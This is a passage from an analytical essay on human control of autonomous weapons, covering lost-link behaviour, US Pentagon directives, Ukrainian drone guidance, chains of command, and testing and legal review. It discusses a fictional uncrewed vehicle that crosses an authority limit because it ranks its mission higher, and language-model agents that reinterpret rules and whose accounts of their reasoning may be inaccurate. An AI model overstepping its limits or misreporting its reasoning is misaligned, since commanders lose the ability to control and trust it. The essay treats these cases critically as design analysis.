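Returning to base also requires accurate navigation. In December 2011 Iran displayed a captured American RQ-170 surveillance drone and claimed to have cut its control link and fed it false satellite positions until it landed in Iran. If this account is true, the drone's attempt to return to base led to its capture. American officials attributed the loss to a malfunction.

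Navigating by camera makes this harder. Ukraine's defence ministry, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026), describes drones that work out where they are by comparing the roads and rivers below with stored satellite images. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports a similar method on the Russian side. The technique can help a drone return or stay inside a boundary, as well as reach its target, but it doesn't restore the operator's power to stop the drone.

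### The American rule on lost communications

In 2012, the Department of Defense required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, with "degraded or lost communications", the system would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The word "degraded" matters because a link often fails gradually. For instance, the video may freeze while orders still get through.

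This rule excluded only the last behaviour in the table. A drone could return, wait, land or fly on to a target that a person had selected, even if nobody could call it back. The directive did not ban searching absolutely, because it let three senior officials approve weapons that fell outside the rule, once before formal development and again before fielding.

The Department of Defense's 2023 text omits the sentence and has no other passage on what a weapon should do when it loses contact. Much of the sentence's effect remains through the requirement for senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons avoid that review only if they have no mode in which they are "intended to function" as autonomous weapons. A drone that starts searching for targets when its link fails has such a mode, so it needs the review unless another exemption applies, such as the one for defending crewed ships.

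The time-and-area requirement also helps. A weapon that reaches those limits without a link cannot get more input from its operator, so it must end the engagement. But a drone that loses contact while still within its time and area limits may continue the engagement.

*DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the official announcement, said the directive's core "remains unchanged". Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense also thought the new version clarified the review process without adding major limits. The drafters may have considered the old sentence redundant, since a weapon that picks its own targets is not semi-autonomous under the definition. Dropping it was still a loss, because the 2012 text gave engineers a specific behaviour to build and test for a specific failure, and they must now infer it from a definition and an exemption.

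The rewrite that the White House ordered in June 2026 could restore the sentence. US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hurried revision and said the existing procedures ensure that weapons "allow for termination". This is true only in a limited sense, because the directive lets a weapon meet the requirement by ending its own engagement, and only operator-supervised weapons must give a person the means to end it. Outsiders also can't check how the Pentagon has applied these rules to particular drones, because it has been "largely unforthcoming" about this, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

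### How jamming moved guidance onto the drone in Ukraine

In Ukraine both armies jam so heavily that drones routinely lose their link during an attack. Many of these are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. When jamming cuts the connection near the target, a drone without onboard guidance usually misses. A Ukrainian soldier with the call sign Mex, who hit a tank with a drone that had such guidance, says in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* that without the guidance "we simply could not hit it".

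According to Trench Art, short-range FPV drones were the first to get this guidance on a large scale, in 2025, and longer-range fixed-wing "middle strike" drones followed in 2026.

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test flight of the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a drone made by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company whose drones dozens of military units already use. The pilot flew it by hand, chose a target on his monitor and waited for a red flash, which meant the drone had locked on. He then let go of the control stick, and a small onboard computer steered the drone to the target. The computer can take over for the last 500 metres, or about 18 seconds at 100 kilometres per hour.

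The company told NPR that its safeguards include having humans select the target. In the test, the target was an old car driven by an employee. The software followed the car because the pilot had selected it, and it would presumably have followed a farmer's car if the pilot had selected that instead.

A human can keep some control after onboard guidance takes over. On the LITAVR, a Ukrainian drone that attacks other aircraft, the operator confirms the target from up to 2 kilometres away and presses a button, after which the drone flies itself. *LITAVR drone interceptors get terminal guidance system* says the pilot can still adjust the thrust or blow up the drone by remote control. The pilot can therefore stop the attack as long as the link works.

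In all these designs a human chooses the target and the software only tracks it, so the weapon is semi-autonomous by the American definition. That still seems to be the usual arrangement. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard says the functions in use include tracking, assisted navigation and locking on by camera, but that the technology falls short of a fully independent "killer robot". Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reports that pilots still fly the drones by hand until the drones are near the target, and doubts that full autonomy would be militarily desirable.

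An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes an operator guiding a drone to the right area, where it can search for and identify the target on its own if contact fails. The drone is selecting the target if the operator had picked only an area and a type of vehicle, but not if it is trying to find a particular vehicle the operator had already picked. The expert warns that errors on a 200-kilometre flight could make such a drone a danger to friendly forces or civilians.

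A drone that is only meant to track a target can end up selecting one. Suppose a locked-on drone loses sight of a lorry under trees for three seconds. At 50 kilometres per hour, the lorry travels about 40 metres before the drone can see it again, and two similar lorries may come out from the trees. If the software follows the one that looks more like its last image, it has replaced the human's choice with a guess. Engineers can limit this by making the drone break off when the picture is ambiguous or the gap lasts too long, but it will then lose some real targets.

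Reported success rates don't measure how often this goes wrong. StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* claims that the P1-Sun Long, an interceptor drone whose software spots a target before the operator clicks to approve it, destroys Russian attack drones "nearly every time". Even if accurate, that claim covers only whether the interceptor hit what it locked onto. By that measure, a drone that locked onto the wrong lorry and destroyed it could count as a success.

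Both armies also fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre back to the pilot. Radio jamming doesn't affect the fibre, so the pilot can see the target and steer until impact. However, the fibre can snag or break, and its length limits the drone's range.

### A bus arrives after contact is lost

Suppose an officer approves an attack on a military lorry parked beside a road. The drone then loses contact, and before it arrives a bus stops next to the lorry. The officer's decision was sound, and the operator might have called off the attack if the link had been working.

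| Behaviour | Outcome with the bus there | Outcome if no bus had come |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The passengers live and the lorry survives | The force gives up a good attack |
| Circle and wait | The passengers are safe for now, and the operator may see the bus if contact returns | The attack comes late or never |
| Land or disarm | The passengers are probably safe if the drone comes down elsewhere | The force loses the attack and perhaps the drone |
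| Continue | The explosion hits the lorry and the bus | The attack succeeds |
| Search | The drone may hit both, mistake the bus for a target or attack another vehicle | The drone may hit the lorry or something nobody approved |

Searching is hard to defend here because it endangers the passengers much as continuing does, and it can also endanger people nowhere near the lorry.

Whether the drone should continue or break off depends largely on how long it will fly without contact. Let q be the chance that civilians arrive before impact. By the same reasoning as for the air-defence battery, breaking off does less expected harm when q is greater than L / (C + L), where L is now the harm from giving up the attack and C is the net harm from an attack that kills the passengers. If C is 20 times L, the threshold is about 5%.

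Suppose civilian vehicles stop beside the lorry at random, three times an hour on average, and stay there. The chance that one arrives during an 18-second final approach is about 1.5%, so continuing is the better rule. If the drone loses contact 20 minutes before impact, the chance is about 63%, and it should break off. The two rules do equally well when contact is lost about one minute before impact. On a busier road with 30 such stops an hour, the chance is about 14% even for the final 18 seconds.

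A sensible policy could therefore let a drone continue if it loses contact in the final minute and make it circle or return if it loses contact earlier, with a shorter cut-off for busy places. The officer could set the cut-off when giving approval. The numbers are invented, and a real officer would have only a rough idea of the traffic, but the difference between 18 seconds and 20 minutes is large enough that the policy would hold even if the estimate were poor.

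The lost link also does not account for every death in this example. If the bus stops two seconds before impact, even a pilot with a perfect picture would probably react too late. Losing contact adds only the deaths that the operator would have prevented, so it matters more on long flights, when the operator would have time to notice a change and act on it.

### Weapons that nobody can call back

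A force may want its enemy to know that its weapons will continue without a link, because jamming then does less to protect the target and the enemy has less reason to jam. The American economist Thomas Schelling argued more broadly in the 1960s that giving up the power to back down can make a threat more believable. A government that can still recall its drones may face pressure to do so, and its enemy may count on that.

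The commitment works as a threat only if the other side knows about it in time. Under the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which dates from the 1980s, loss of contact with the leadership was reportedly one condition for letting officers in a bunker launch nuclear missiles. Moscow kept the system secret during the Cold War, which limited its deterrent effect.

If a weapon cannot be recalled, nobody can correct a mistake discovered during its flight, either. An FPV drone on its final approach is in this state for seconds, but a long-range drone covering 1,000 kilometres at 180 kilometres per hour flies for about five and a half hours. In that time an analyst may find that the target is a school, or the two governments may agree to a ceasefire. Without a working link, the drone attacks anyway, and if there is a ceasefire, the other side may reasonably take the attack for a deliberate breach.

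American nuclear forces have used both kinds of weapon. Under a Cold War procedure known as "fail-safe", bombers flew to a set point and turned back unless they received a coded order to go on. Commanders could therefore send the bombers up on a doubtful warning and let them return if it proved false. A ballistic missile takes about half an hour to reach another continent and cannot be recalled, so the decision to launch one is far more consequential than the decision to send up bombers.

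The United States fits ballistic missiles with a radio-controlled destruct system for test flights, in case one goes off course. It leaves the system off the missiles it keeps ready for war. One argument for this is that an enemy who obtained the codes could destroy the missiles in flight.

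## Who may give orders to the machine, and how orders are passed down

A missile's receiver can check a destruct code but not who sent it, and orders to attack have the same weakness. A force that gives orders to machines therefore has to decide in advance who may give them, how the machine checks them and how long they last.

### Six elements of a chain of command

| Element | Rule | Error it prevents |
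|---|---|---|
| Authenticated orders | The weapon acts only on orders with a valid code | It obeys an enemy, or a friend with no authority over it |
| One responsible commander | Only one named person at a time may order an attack | Two officers each assume that the other has checked the target |
| Handover | Control passes only when the new operator accepts it | Nobody is in control, or the new operator inherits an attack they know nothing about |
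| Priority | A fixed rule settles which of two conflicting orders applies | The weapon carries out an attack that a superior has cancelled |
| Delegated authority with an expiry | Permission covers stated acts and ends at a stated time | The weapon attacks under permission that no longer reflects the commander's wishes |
| Record | The system stores each order with its sender, time and supporting data | Investigators blame the wrong person or cause, and the error recurs |

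A valid code shows that the sender had the right key, but not that the sender was authorized to give the order. A sergeant using a captain's unlocked terminal can send orders with valid codes. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that existing protocols for AI software in general can confirm that a program has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it that authority.

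Blycha and colleagues propose registering each military system under a named accountable officer and turning the mission plan into rules that the machine's own hardware checks before each action. Every subordinate machine would get a credential that could narrow the authority it received from above but never widen it. Cancelling the credential at the top would cancel all those below it. This is still only a proposal, and its worked example is a fictional rescue drone. They leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper and list testing as an open question.

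The design can also require several officers to approve certain attacks, so that one stolen key or compromised computer cannot authorise force. This causes delays when officers cannot be reached. If each officer is reachable 90% of the time, independently of the others, a rule requiring approval from two particular officers can be met 81% of the time, and a rule requiring any two of three can be met about 97% of the time. One commander should still be responsible for the attack, because otherwise each approver may rely on the others to examine it closely.

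Handing over control of a machine is risky even when it carries no weapons. In April 2006 an unarmed American border-patrol drone, a Predator B, crashed near Nogales, Arizona, after the pilot's console froze and the pilot moved to the one beside it. A lever on the second console was set to cut off the engine's fuel. Investigators found that the pilot had not followed the checklist for switching consoles, which called for matching the controls first.

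An armed drone's operator may also approve a strike on a lorry and go off shift before the attack is finished, and the next operator may not know why it was approved. The simplest safeguard is to cancel all pending approvals at handover, so that the new operator has to look at the target and decide again. Under this rule, planners should avoid handovers in the middle of an attack.

Conflicting orders can arise without anyone behaving badly. Suppose a headquarters sends "hold fire" at 14:02:05, and an operator who has not heard about it sends "attack" at 14:02:10. The hold goes through a relay and reaches the drone at 14:02:12. If the drone follows the order with the latest sending time, it attacks. It holds fire if the higher rank prevails, or if any valid order to hold overrides any order to attack. If a hold always overrides an attack, a junior observer who sees a bus can stop the strike,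 but a stolen key also becomes more useful to an enemy. The force must also decide who may lift a hold, or one mistaken order could keep an air-defence battery from firing during a raid.

Delegated authority should shrink as it passes down. If a general permits attacks on radars in a valley until 18:00, a colonel may pass on permission for the northern half until 16:00, but not permission to attack lorries or to continue until 20:00. Short permissions limit the harm if a drone misses a cancellation. If permission lasts five minutes and the drone renews it by radio, the drone can act on a cancelled permission for at most five minutes. However, an enemy can also end the drone's authority to attack by jamming its radio for that long. The drone also needs its own clock. If it relied on satellite navigation signals for the time, an enemy could fake them to set the clock back, and the drone would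 treat an expired permission as valid.

The record helps a force avoid later mistakes, though it can't prevent the first. The *Vincennes*'s tapes held the airliner's correct altitude, so investigators could show that the crew had misreported it. When software interprets an order, the record should contain both the order and the interpretation.

### Detailed orders and mission command

All six elements govern who gives an order and when it applies. How much discretion the order should leave the subordinate is a separate choice.

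A detailed order states what to do and how to do it. In mission command, a superior states the purpose, the result they want and the limits, and lets the subordinate choose the method. Mission command goes back to the Prussian army. NATO has adopted it as its command philosophy, though armies differ in how far they practise it, as Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues note in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026).

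Detailed orders are easier to check beforehand, but they fail when events depart from the plan. In an earlier chapter also called *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed plan divided into phases nearly led to disaster for the British. Under mission command, a subordinate can abandon a failing plan and still pursue its purpose, but may misunderstand that purpose or assume too much authority. Armies reduce that risk through years of shared training, in which officers learn what their superiors are likely to want.

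Most automatic weapons work from detailed orders. For example, an Aegis crew lists the conditions for firing, and the computer applies them. Mission command would require giving the machine the commander's intent.

### Turning intent into targets, constraints and priorities

Machines already act on intent in a limited sense. A route planner, for example, receives a destination and works out the route. But in mission command, the intent also includes the reason for the goal, so that the subordinate can recognise when the goal no longer serves its purpose.

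Suppose a colonel wants to stop an enemy column from crossing a bridge before dawn, so that the villagers on the near side have time to leave. A lieutenant who knows this would stop attacking once the villagers were safe, unless there was another reason to go on. An engineer preparing a drone for the same task has to turn the purpose into something software can check:

- **Target:** military vehicles.
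- **Constraints:** attack only within 1 kilometre of the bridge and before 06:00, and do not damage the bridge.
- **Priority:** tanks before lorries.

The order no longer mentions the villagers. If they have all left by 03:00, the drone keeps attacking for three more hours. If some of them flee in abandoned army lorries, it may attack them. The engineer can add a condition for each case, but only after thinking of it.

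Translation can also add decisions that the commander never made. Suppose a commander orders the machine to put concealment before speed, and it can take a 20-minute route with a 10% chance of detection or a 60-minute route with a 9% chance. Software that treats concealment as an absolute priority picks the 60-minute route to cut the chance of detection by one percentage point. Software that accepts at most five extra minutes for each percentage point picks the 20-minute route. Most commanders would want some limit of this kind, but if they don't set one, a programmer will set it for them. The planning screen should therefore show the limit and let the commander change it.

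A commander who writes intent down in this form has to settle questions that a vague order would leave open, and testers can check the result.

### Advance control directives

Devitt proposes doing this work well before an operation, in what she calls an advance control directive. The directive is for weapons that act too fast for a person to follow or too slowly for anyone to stay attentive.

A team that includes the commander, lawyers and technical experts would first run the system through simulated scenarios. They would slow down a fast system to examine each of its choices, and speed up a slow one, such as an undersea drone on a long patrol. The commander would then sign a directive that sets out, among other things:

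- what the system can do, and the terrain and weather it needs
- the missions it may carry out, and their limits
- the commander's goals and attitude to risk
- who is responsible for each function
- what the system must record for later review

In the field, the system would compare its sensor data with the scenarios in the directive and act only as the directive allows. This is meant to prevent a commander from approving a weapon without understanding what it will do. Devitt argues that commanders who received only partial information did not make a free decision and so cannot be fully responsible for it.

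She assumes that trust between people and military AI can rest on an explicit contract. Reviewers could then check the system's actions against the contract's terms. Her model is the advance care directive, a document that appeared in the 1970s, in which patients state what treatment they would refuse if they became unable to decide.

The comparison has several weak points, some of which Devitt raises herself. She acknowledges ample evidence that care directives often fail to affect important outcomes, because a patient's condition changes quickly and few people can foresee the choices they will face. War is probably at least as hard to foresee. She also accepts that a contract may not explain behaviour that emerges unexpectedly from a complex system.

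A commander also differs from a patient in risking other people's bodies rather than their own. Devitt replies that commanders risk legal responsibility and moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something wrong. Those risks give commanders a reason to be careful, but people near the target still have no say in the risk they face.

A machine also cannot agree to a contract or suffer for breaking one, so the obligations fall on the commander and the developer, and the directive is in effect a signed specification. When a care directive does not cover a situation, a doctor or relative can ask what the patient would have wanted, but a weapon out of contact has nobody to interpret its directive in this way.

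Devitt's best reply is that machines, unlike patients, can be confined to a few functions and will not change their minds about the agreement. This suggests using directives where little can vary. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether civilians are present or the navigation signal is sound, produce 1,024 combinations. A team that spent five minutes reviewing each would need about 85 hours. Twenty conditions produce over a million combinations, too many to review one by one. Devitt's less controversial examples include a torpedo sent to disable a ship and a robot that looks for trapped miners. She does not endorse any particular weapon, but argues that any autonomous weapon a force considers justified should have a directive.

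### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues borrow the phrase "meaningful human command" from Devitt but use it differently. Devitt expects orders for machines to be more detailed than orders for people, with many more options worked out in advance. Hepworth and colleagues want to extend mission command to machines, so that a commander states an intent and the machine chooses how to achieve it. The machine could also divide the task and delegate parts to other machines.

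They offer this as an alternative to "meaningful human control", a common phrase in the debate over these weapons, which they take to mean that a person supervises the system and can intervene. They object that such supervision depends on a radio link the enemy can jam, and that waiting for a person gives up the machine's speed. They argue that people remain responsible even without constant control, because people still decide to build, deploy and use the system. That is correct, but having someone to hold responsible does not by itself prevent a mistaken attack.

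In one fictional example, an uncrewed vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to put concealment before speed, and to send a notification and a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the only workable detour adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message asking for guidance, but the message fails and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander later approves the detour.

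Hepworth and colleagues count this as disciplined initiative, their term for independent action that stays within the commander's intent. For an ambulance they are probably right, since waiting might have killed the soldier and the detour endangered few other people. But the software crossed a limit on its authority because it ranked the mission's purpose higher. An attack drone built on the same principle could lose contact and leave its permitted area because its commander wanted the target destroyed. Designers therefore have to separate preferences that the software may trade against each other, such as the 5% figure, from limits that it may never cross, such as a boundary around a hospital.

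The paper also draws on the story to assess what machines can do. In 2020 Robert Bunker rated machines against seven principles of mission command for the Association of the United States Army. He judged that they could be competent and accept risk but could not take part in mutual trust, and answered "yes and no" for shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all four mixed ratings to "yes", with qualifications for understanding and initiative, citing the story and advances in AI. Since they decided how the fictional vehicle would behave, the story can illustrate the new ratings but cannot support them.

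### When software interprets the order

Large language models, AI systems trained to process and produce text, appear to make it easier to convey intent to a machine. In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that would let people direct groups of uncrewed vehicles in plain language. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that such systems take over decisions that people need to make.

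She focuses on AI agents, in which a language model plans a task, uses sensors and other software to carry it out, checks the results and tries again. Most of her examples are of software that merges battlefield data and manages forces, and she says it is unclear how far armed forces have got with it. A commander might tell such an agent to find which of several lorries is carrying a hostage. The agent would decide which cameras to use, how to weigh conflicting reports and when it had enough evidence.

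An agent can decide when to ask for human input, whereas older software asks at points that engineers fixed in advance. Even if engineers write an explicit rule, such as "ask if the identification is doubtful", the language model may still determine what counts as "doubtful". The agent's memory of earlier cases can change that interpretation, so it may treat two situations differently even if they look the same to its operator.

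Davidovic argues that human judgment matters only if it helps explain why a force struck one target and not another. The main explanation is usually the data used to single out the target. If an agent selects and interprets that data, the officer who approves the strike adds little. She compares the officer to a prosecutor who approves charges against an innocent man because the police left out his alibi.

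One objection is that people exercise judgment when they design and test the agent. Davidovic replies that an agent rewrites its sub-goals as it works, so the developers' intentions may be too remote to explain a particular strike. Another objection is that people could supervise the agent while it works. She thinks the agent would process too much information for anyone to follow without a second AI system, which would also have to interpret information.

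Her argument may be too broad, because it also applies to human analysts, who decide what a commander sees, as her own comparison shows. A commander can ask an analyst what they left out and hold them responsible for it. Asking an agent is less useful, because a language model's account of its reasoning may not match how it produced the answer. So how strong her argument is depends on whether a person can access the evidence the agent discarded, which will vary by system.

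She considers a ban unrealistic and suggests, among other measures, keeping some parts of the control software where the language model cannot reinterpret them. This is a good rule for weapons, since a language model could turn a spoken order into a proposed attack while ordinary code outside its control checks the area, the expiry time and the need for approval.

### An ambiguous order to an uncrewed wingman

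Several air forces are developing uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside crewed fighters. The US Air Force calls its version Collaborative Combat Aircraft. The pilot has to fly the fighter while directing the uncrewed aircraft, which limits how many they can manage.

| Function | Pilot | Uncrewed aircraft | Distant commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Chooses the formation and general direction | Flies itself and avoids collisions | Sets boundaries and safe corridors |
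| Sensing | Chooses where to search | Runs its radar and forms tracks | Sends data from other sensors and flight plans |
| Target nomination | Accepts or rejects each proposed target | Proposes targets | Decides which kinds of target are allowed |
| Weapon release | Approves each attack | Checks the approval against its limits, then fires | Sets the weapons control order and can forbid an attack |

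Suppose the pilot and one uncrewed aircraft meet two enemy fighters, one behind the other. An airliner that has strayed off its route is flying farther back. The uncrewed aircraft's radar has detected the airliner but not identified it, and the pilot's display does not show it. The pilot says, "Take the trailing one," meaning the rear fighter. On the uncrewed aircraft's radar, the trailing aircraft is the airliner.

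Authentication does not help, because the order does come from the responsible commander. It also conflicts with no other order, but its wording is ambiguous. "Take" could mean attack or follow, and "the trailing one" could be the fighter or the airliner, so the order has four possible meanings. Software with a fixed list of commands would reject "take" and make the pilot repeat the order. A language model might prompt the pilot to specify the aircraft, or it might treat the order as clear and select the airliner.

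The distant commander's limits come next. Under "weapons tight", the uncrewed aircraft may fire only at aircraft identified as hostile, so its software blocks an attack on the airliner. The software would not block the attack under "weapons free", or under "weapons tight" if it had wrongly identified the airliner as hostile.

The uncrewed aircraft can also repeat the order back before acting. If it only announces "attack track 12", a busy pilot may confirm without noticing that track 12 is missing from the display. A better design would mark the proposed target on the display with its distance and identity, so the pilot would see the airliner for the first time. If this takes four seconds and the aircraft are closing at 600 metres per second, the distance between them shrinks by 2.4 kilometres, which matters little in most long-range fights.

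The distant commander may have the airliner's flight plan, but it is useful only if it reaches the pilot or the uncrewed aircraft before the attack. If the pilot has to return to base and hands over control, the "take" order should lapse, because the next pilot cannot know what the first pilot meant by it.

Air forces already reduce ambiguity with code words, such as "cleared hot" for permission to release weapons on a ground target. A code word would remove the ambiguity in "take" but not in "the trailing one", which was ambiguous because the pilot and the machine had different pictures. Restricting the pilot to targets on their own display would have protected the airliner, but the pilot could not then select targets that only the uncrewed aircraft can see. Sharing one picture is the better solution while the data link works. When the link fails, the uncrewed aircraft should attack only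 targets that the pilot has already marked.

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States is reorganising the forces that would use such aircraft. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that on September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems. A preparatory effort called Project Agincourt is meant to get the command ready for initial operations by October 1, 2027.

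The documents behind the plan, as reported, cover organisation, careers, testing and acquisition, but not who may approve, change or stop an individual attack. According to the National Law Review, the memorandum that created Project Agincourt covers investment, staffing and a new way of buying equipment. It calls for moving "decisions and dollars" closer to frontline units, as quoted in MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, but these are decisions about acquisition. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a later memorandum, dated November 30, that sets deadlines for guidance on robotics careers, talks with Congress and the nomination of a commander by January 7, 2027.

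The plan could still affect control in combat. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that the project's leaders said in an October 19 letter that regional commanders should be able to choose their own mix of autonomous systems. That makes sense because operations in Europe and the Pacific are so different. But if each region buys systems with their own codes, displays and command words, an operator from one region may be unable to safely take over a drone from another. Common standards for orders and handovers would reduce that risk, and they would be much easier to set before the purchases than after.

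## How the controls are tested, approved and kept in force

Common standards for handovers help only if the drones follow them, so a force has to test whether they do. A control is harder to test than a warhead because it exists to prevent something rare. A boundary check that works on a quiet test range may not have faced the conditions that would make it fail.

### Checking the software

Verification means checking that software does what its specification requires, and validation means checking that the specification suits the job. The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 could have passed verification, because its computer applied its rules correctly. But the rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad, and engineers could have discovered that only by validating them against the aircraft that would be flying over Iraq.

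Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that simple software never produces a forbidden result. Suppose a drone can fire only if the target is inside the boundary, the permission has not expired and the operator has approved the attack. A proof can cover every combination of these conditions, but it checks only the logic and would not detect that a spoofed satellite signal had given the drone a false position.

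Nobody can write an exact specification of how a missile launcher looks in every light, from every angle and under every kind of netting. Testers therefore have to show image-recognition software many examples and count its mistakes, so the evidence that it works is statistical.

### What 300 successful trials show

If a munition completes 300 independent trials without attacking a wrong target, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1% per trial. A munition with a failure rate of p has a (1 − p)³⁰⁰ chance of completing all 300 trials without a failure, which is about 4.9% when p is 1% and lower when p is higher. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

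| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

A 1% limit is far too high for some weapons. If each of the 41,000 coalition sorties in Iraq in 2003 had given one Patriot battery one chance to make a mistake, a 1% failure rate would have meant about 410 attacks on friendly aircraft. To show that the rate was below 1 in 41,000, testers would need about 123,000 trials without a failure. No force can fly that many, so most of the trials have to be simulations. But the simulations won't include a broken transponder if the programmers never thought of one.

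The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If testers repeat the same 10 scenarios 30 times each, and the software always responds the same way to a given scenario, they have in effect run only 10 trials. The limit is then about 26%.

Trial results apply only to conditions like those in the trials. Suppose testers have shown that a munition fails at most 1% of the time in open desert, but 10% of its encounters will happen in towns, where it is untested. If it fails 20% of the time in towns, its overall failure rate could be as high as 2.9%. The practical remedy is to keep the munition out of towns until someone has tested it there.

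The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "sufficient confidence" in them but sets no maximum failure rate. An under secretary oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. A single limit for every weapon would make little sense, since a gun that shoots at missiles and a drone that hunts lorries endanger different people. But unless the Pentagon publishes its thresholds, outsiders cannot judge whether 300 trials were enough.

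### Opponents who adapt and crews who make mistakes

Random trials can miss a failure that an enemy could cause on purpose. Suppose the software mistakes a bus for a missile launcher in 1 of every 200 arrangements of light, angle and background. It would have about a 22% chance of passing 300 random trials without a failure, but an enemy who discovered one of those arrangements could reproduce it every day.

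For this reason, the Department of Defense requires tests against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A good test includes a team whose job is to make the weapon fail, with time to study its mistakes and try again. The team produces a list of weaknesses, not a failure rate. If it finds none in two weeks, testers know only that a team of that skill could not find one in that time.

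Tests also have to include the people who will use the weapon. If testers slip 20 false targets into an exercise and a crew rejects 16, the crew's catch rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. Testing more crews would give a better estimate. They should be ordinary crews, some at the end of a night shift, rather than the manufacturer's experts.

Before a weapon is fielded, the department's reviewers must verify that its training, displays and procedures let operators exercise appropriate judgment. Trials can test whether a crew understands the battery's modes, for example by having an officer order the launchers to "ready" while the battery is in automatic mode. In 2003 that order led to the death of an American pilot.

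### Legal review

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but carries out such reviews under its own policy. For autonomous weapons that need senior approval, its directive calls for a preliminary legal review before formal development and a complete one before fielding.

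The legal review of a munition that selects its own targets depends on test results. A lawyer who reviews a rifle can assume that a soldier will choose what to shoot, but for this munition the lawyer has to know how often it confuses a bus with a launcher, and where. The review can also lead to a preset limit, such as permission to use the munition only at sea.

Lawyers review a weapon for the uses its developers expect, often years before anyone launches it. They cannot approve each attack in advance, so a commander can still use a lawful weapon unlawfully.

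### Retesting after a change

On February 25, 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. Congressional investigators later found that a small error in the computer's time calculation grew the longer the system ran. After more than 100 hours, the error was about a third of a second, and the radar was searching for the missile nearly 700 metres from the right place. The Army had not expected anyone to run a battery that long without restarting it. A change in how people use a weapon can make old test results irrelevant.

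Small changes to software can also require a lot of testing. Suppose a battery can be in manual or automatic mode, with its launchers on standby or ready, under one of three weapons control orders, and with its data link working or not. That makes 24 states, and 120 ways to move between them by changing one setting. If engineers add a third mode, there are 36 states and 216 ways to move between them. Testing the new mode alone would miss most of the new ways the battery could fail.

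Under the Pentagon's rules, testers must look for new operating states after a software change and check that critical safety features still work. The director of operational testing can order extra tests of each new state, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require a new trial of the whole system. The military service that owns the weapon must also monitor the environment for changes that call for more testing.

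If engineers retrain the recognition software, the 300 successful trials apply only to the old version. A force that updates its drones monthly and repeats all 300 trials each time would run 3,600 a year. It can save time by testing each version on recorded cases and running field trials only on what has changed. Some of the recordings should stay hidden from the developers, who might otherwise tune the software to pass those tests.

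AI now writes some of the code that engineers must check. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes guidance that took effect on September 8, 2026. Developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified and review it much as they would human-written code. A person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security, and the team must record which models it used. These rules help only if reviewers have time to understand the code, just as officers need time to understand the targets they approve.

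### The American senior review

Some autonomous weapons must be approved by senior Pentagon officials as well as tested. Under the 2023 directive, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development. A second approval is required before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment taking the place of the under secretary for research and engineering.

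In the earlier review, the officials examine the design and the test plans. In the later one, they verify the test results, the training and the arrangements for monitoring the weapon in service. They must also see evidence that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The weapon needs both reviews again if its software, mission, targets, environment or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it.

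The directive exempts four groups of weapons:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that fire only at equipment and defend crewed vehicles, ships or aircraft, or occupied bases, against very fast or very numerous attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that fire only at equipment and defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels
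- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

Exempt weapons still need testing and legal review. The exemption is easy to justify for defending crewed ships, because delay can kill the crew, but harder to justify for defending uncrewed boats. "Equipment" targets can also have people inside them, as an attacking helicopter does.

The greater weakness may be how officials sort weapons into these groups. The service that wants a new missile initially decides whether it counts as semi-autonomous, and has a reason to say yes if saying no would mean two senior reviews. Officials are supposed to document the decision. A working group can advise them, but only if a senior representative of the service asks. The service has the most discretion over homing missiles, because their class can depend on how the crew plans to use them.

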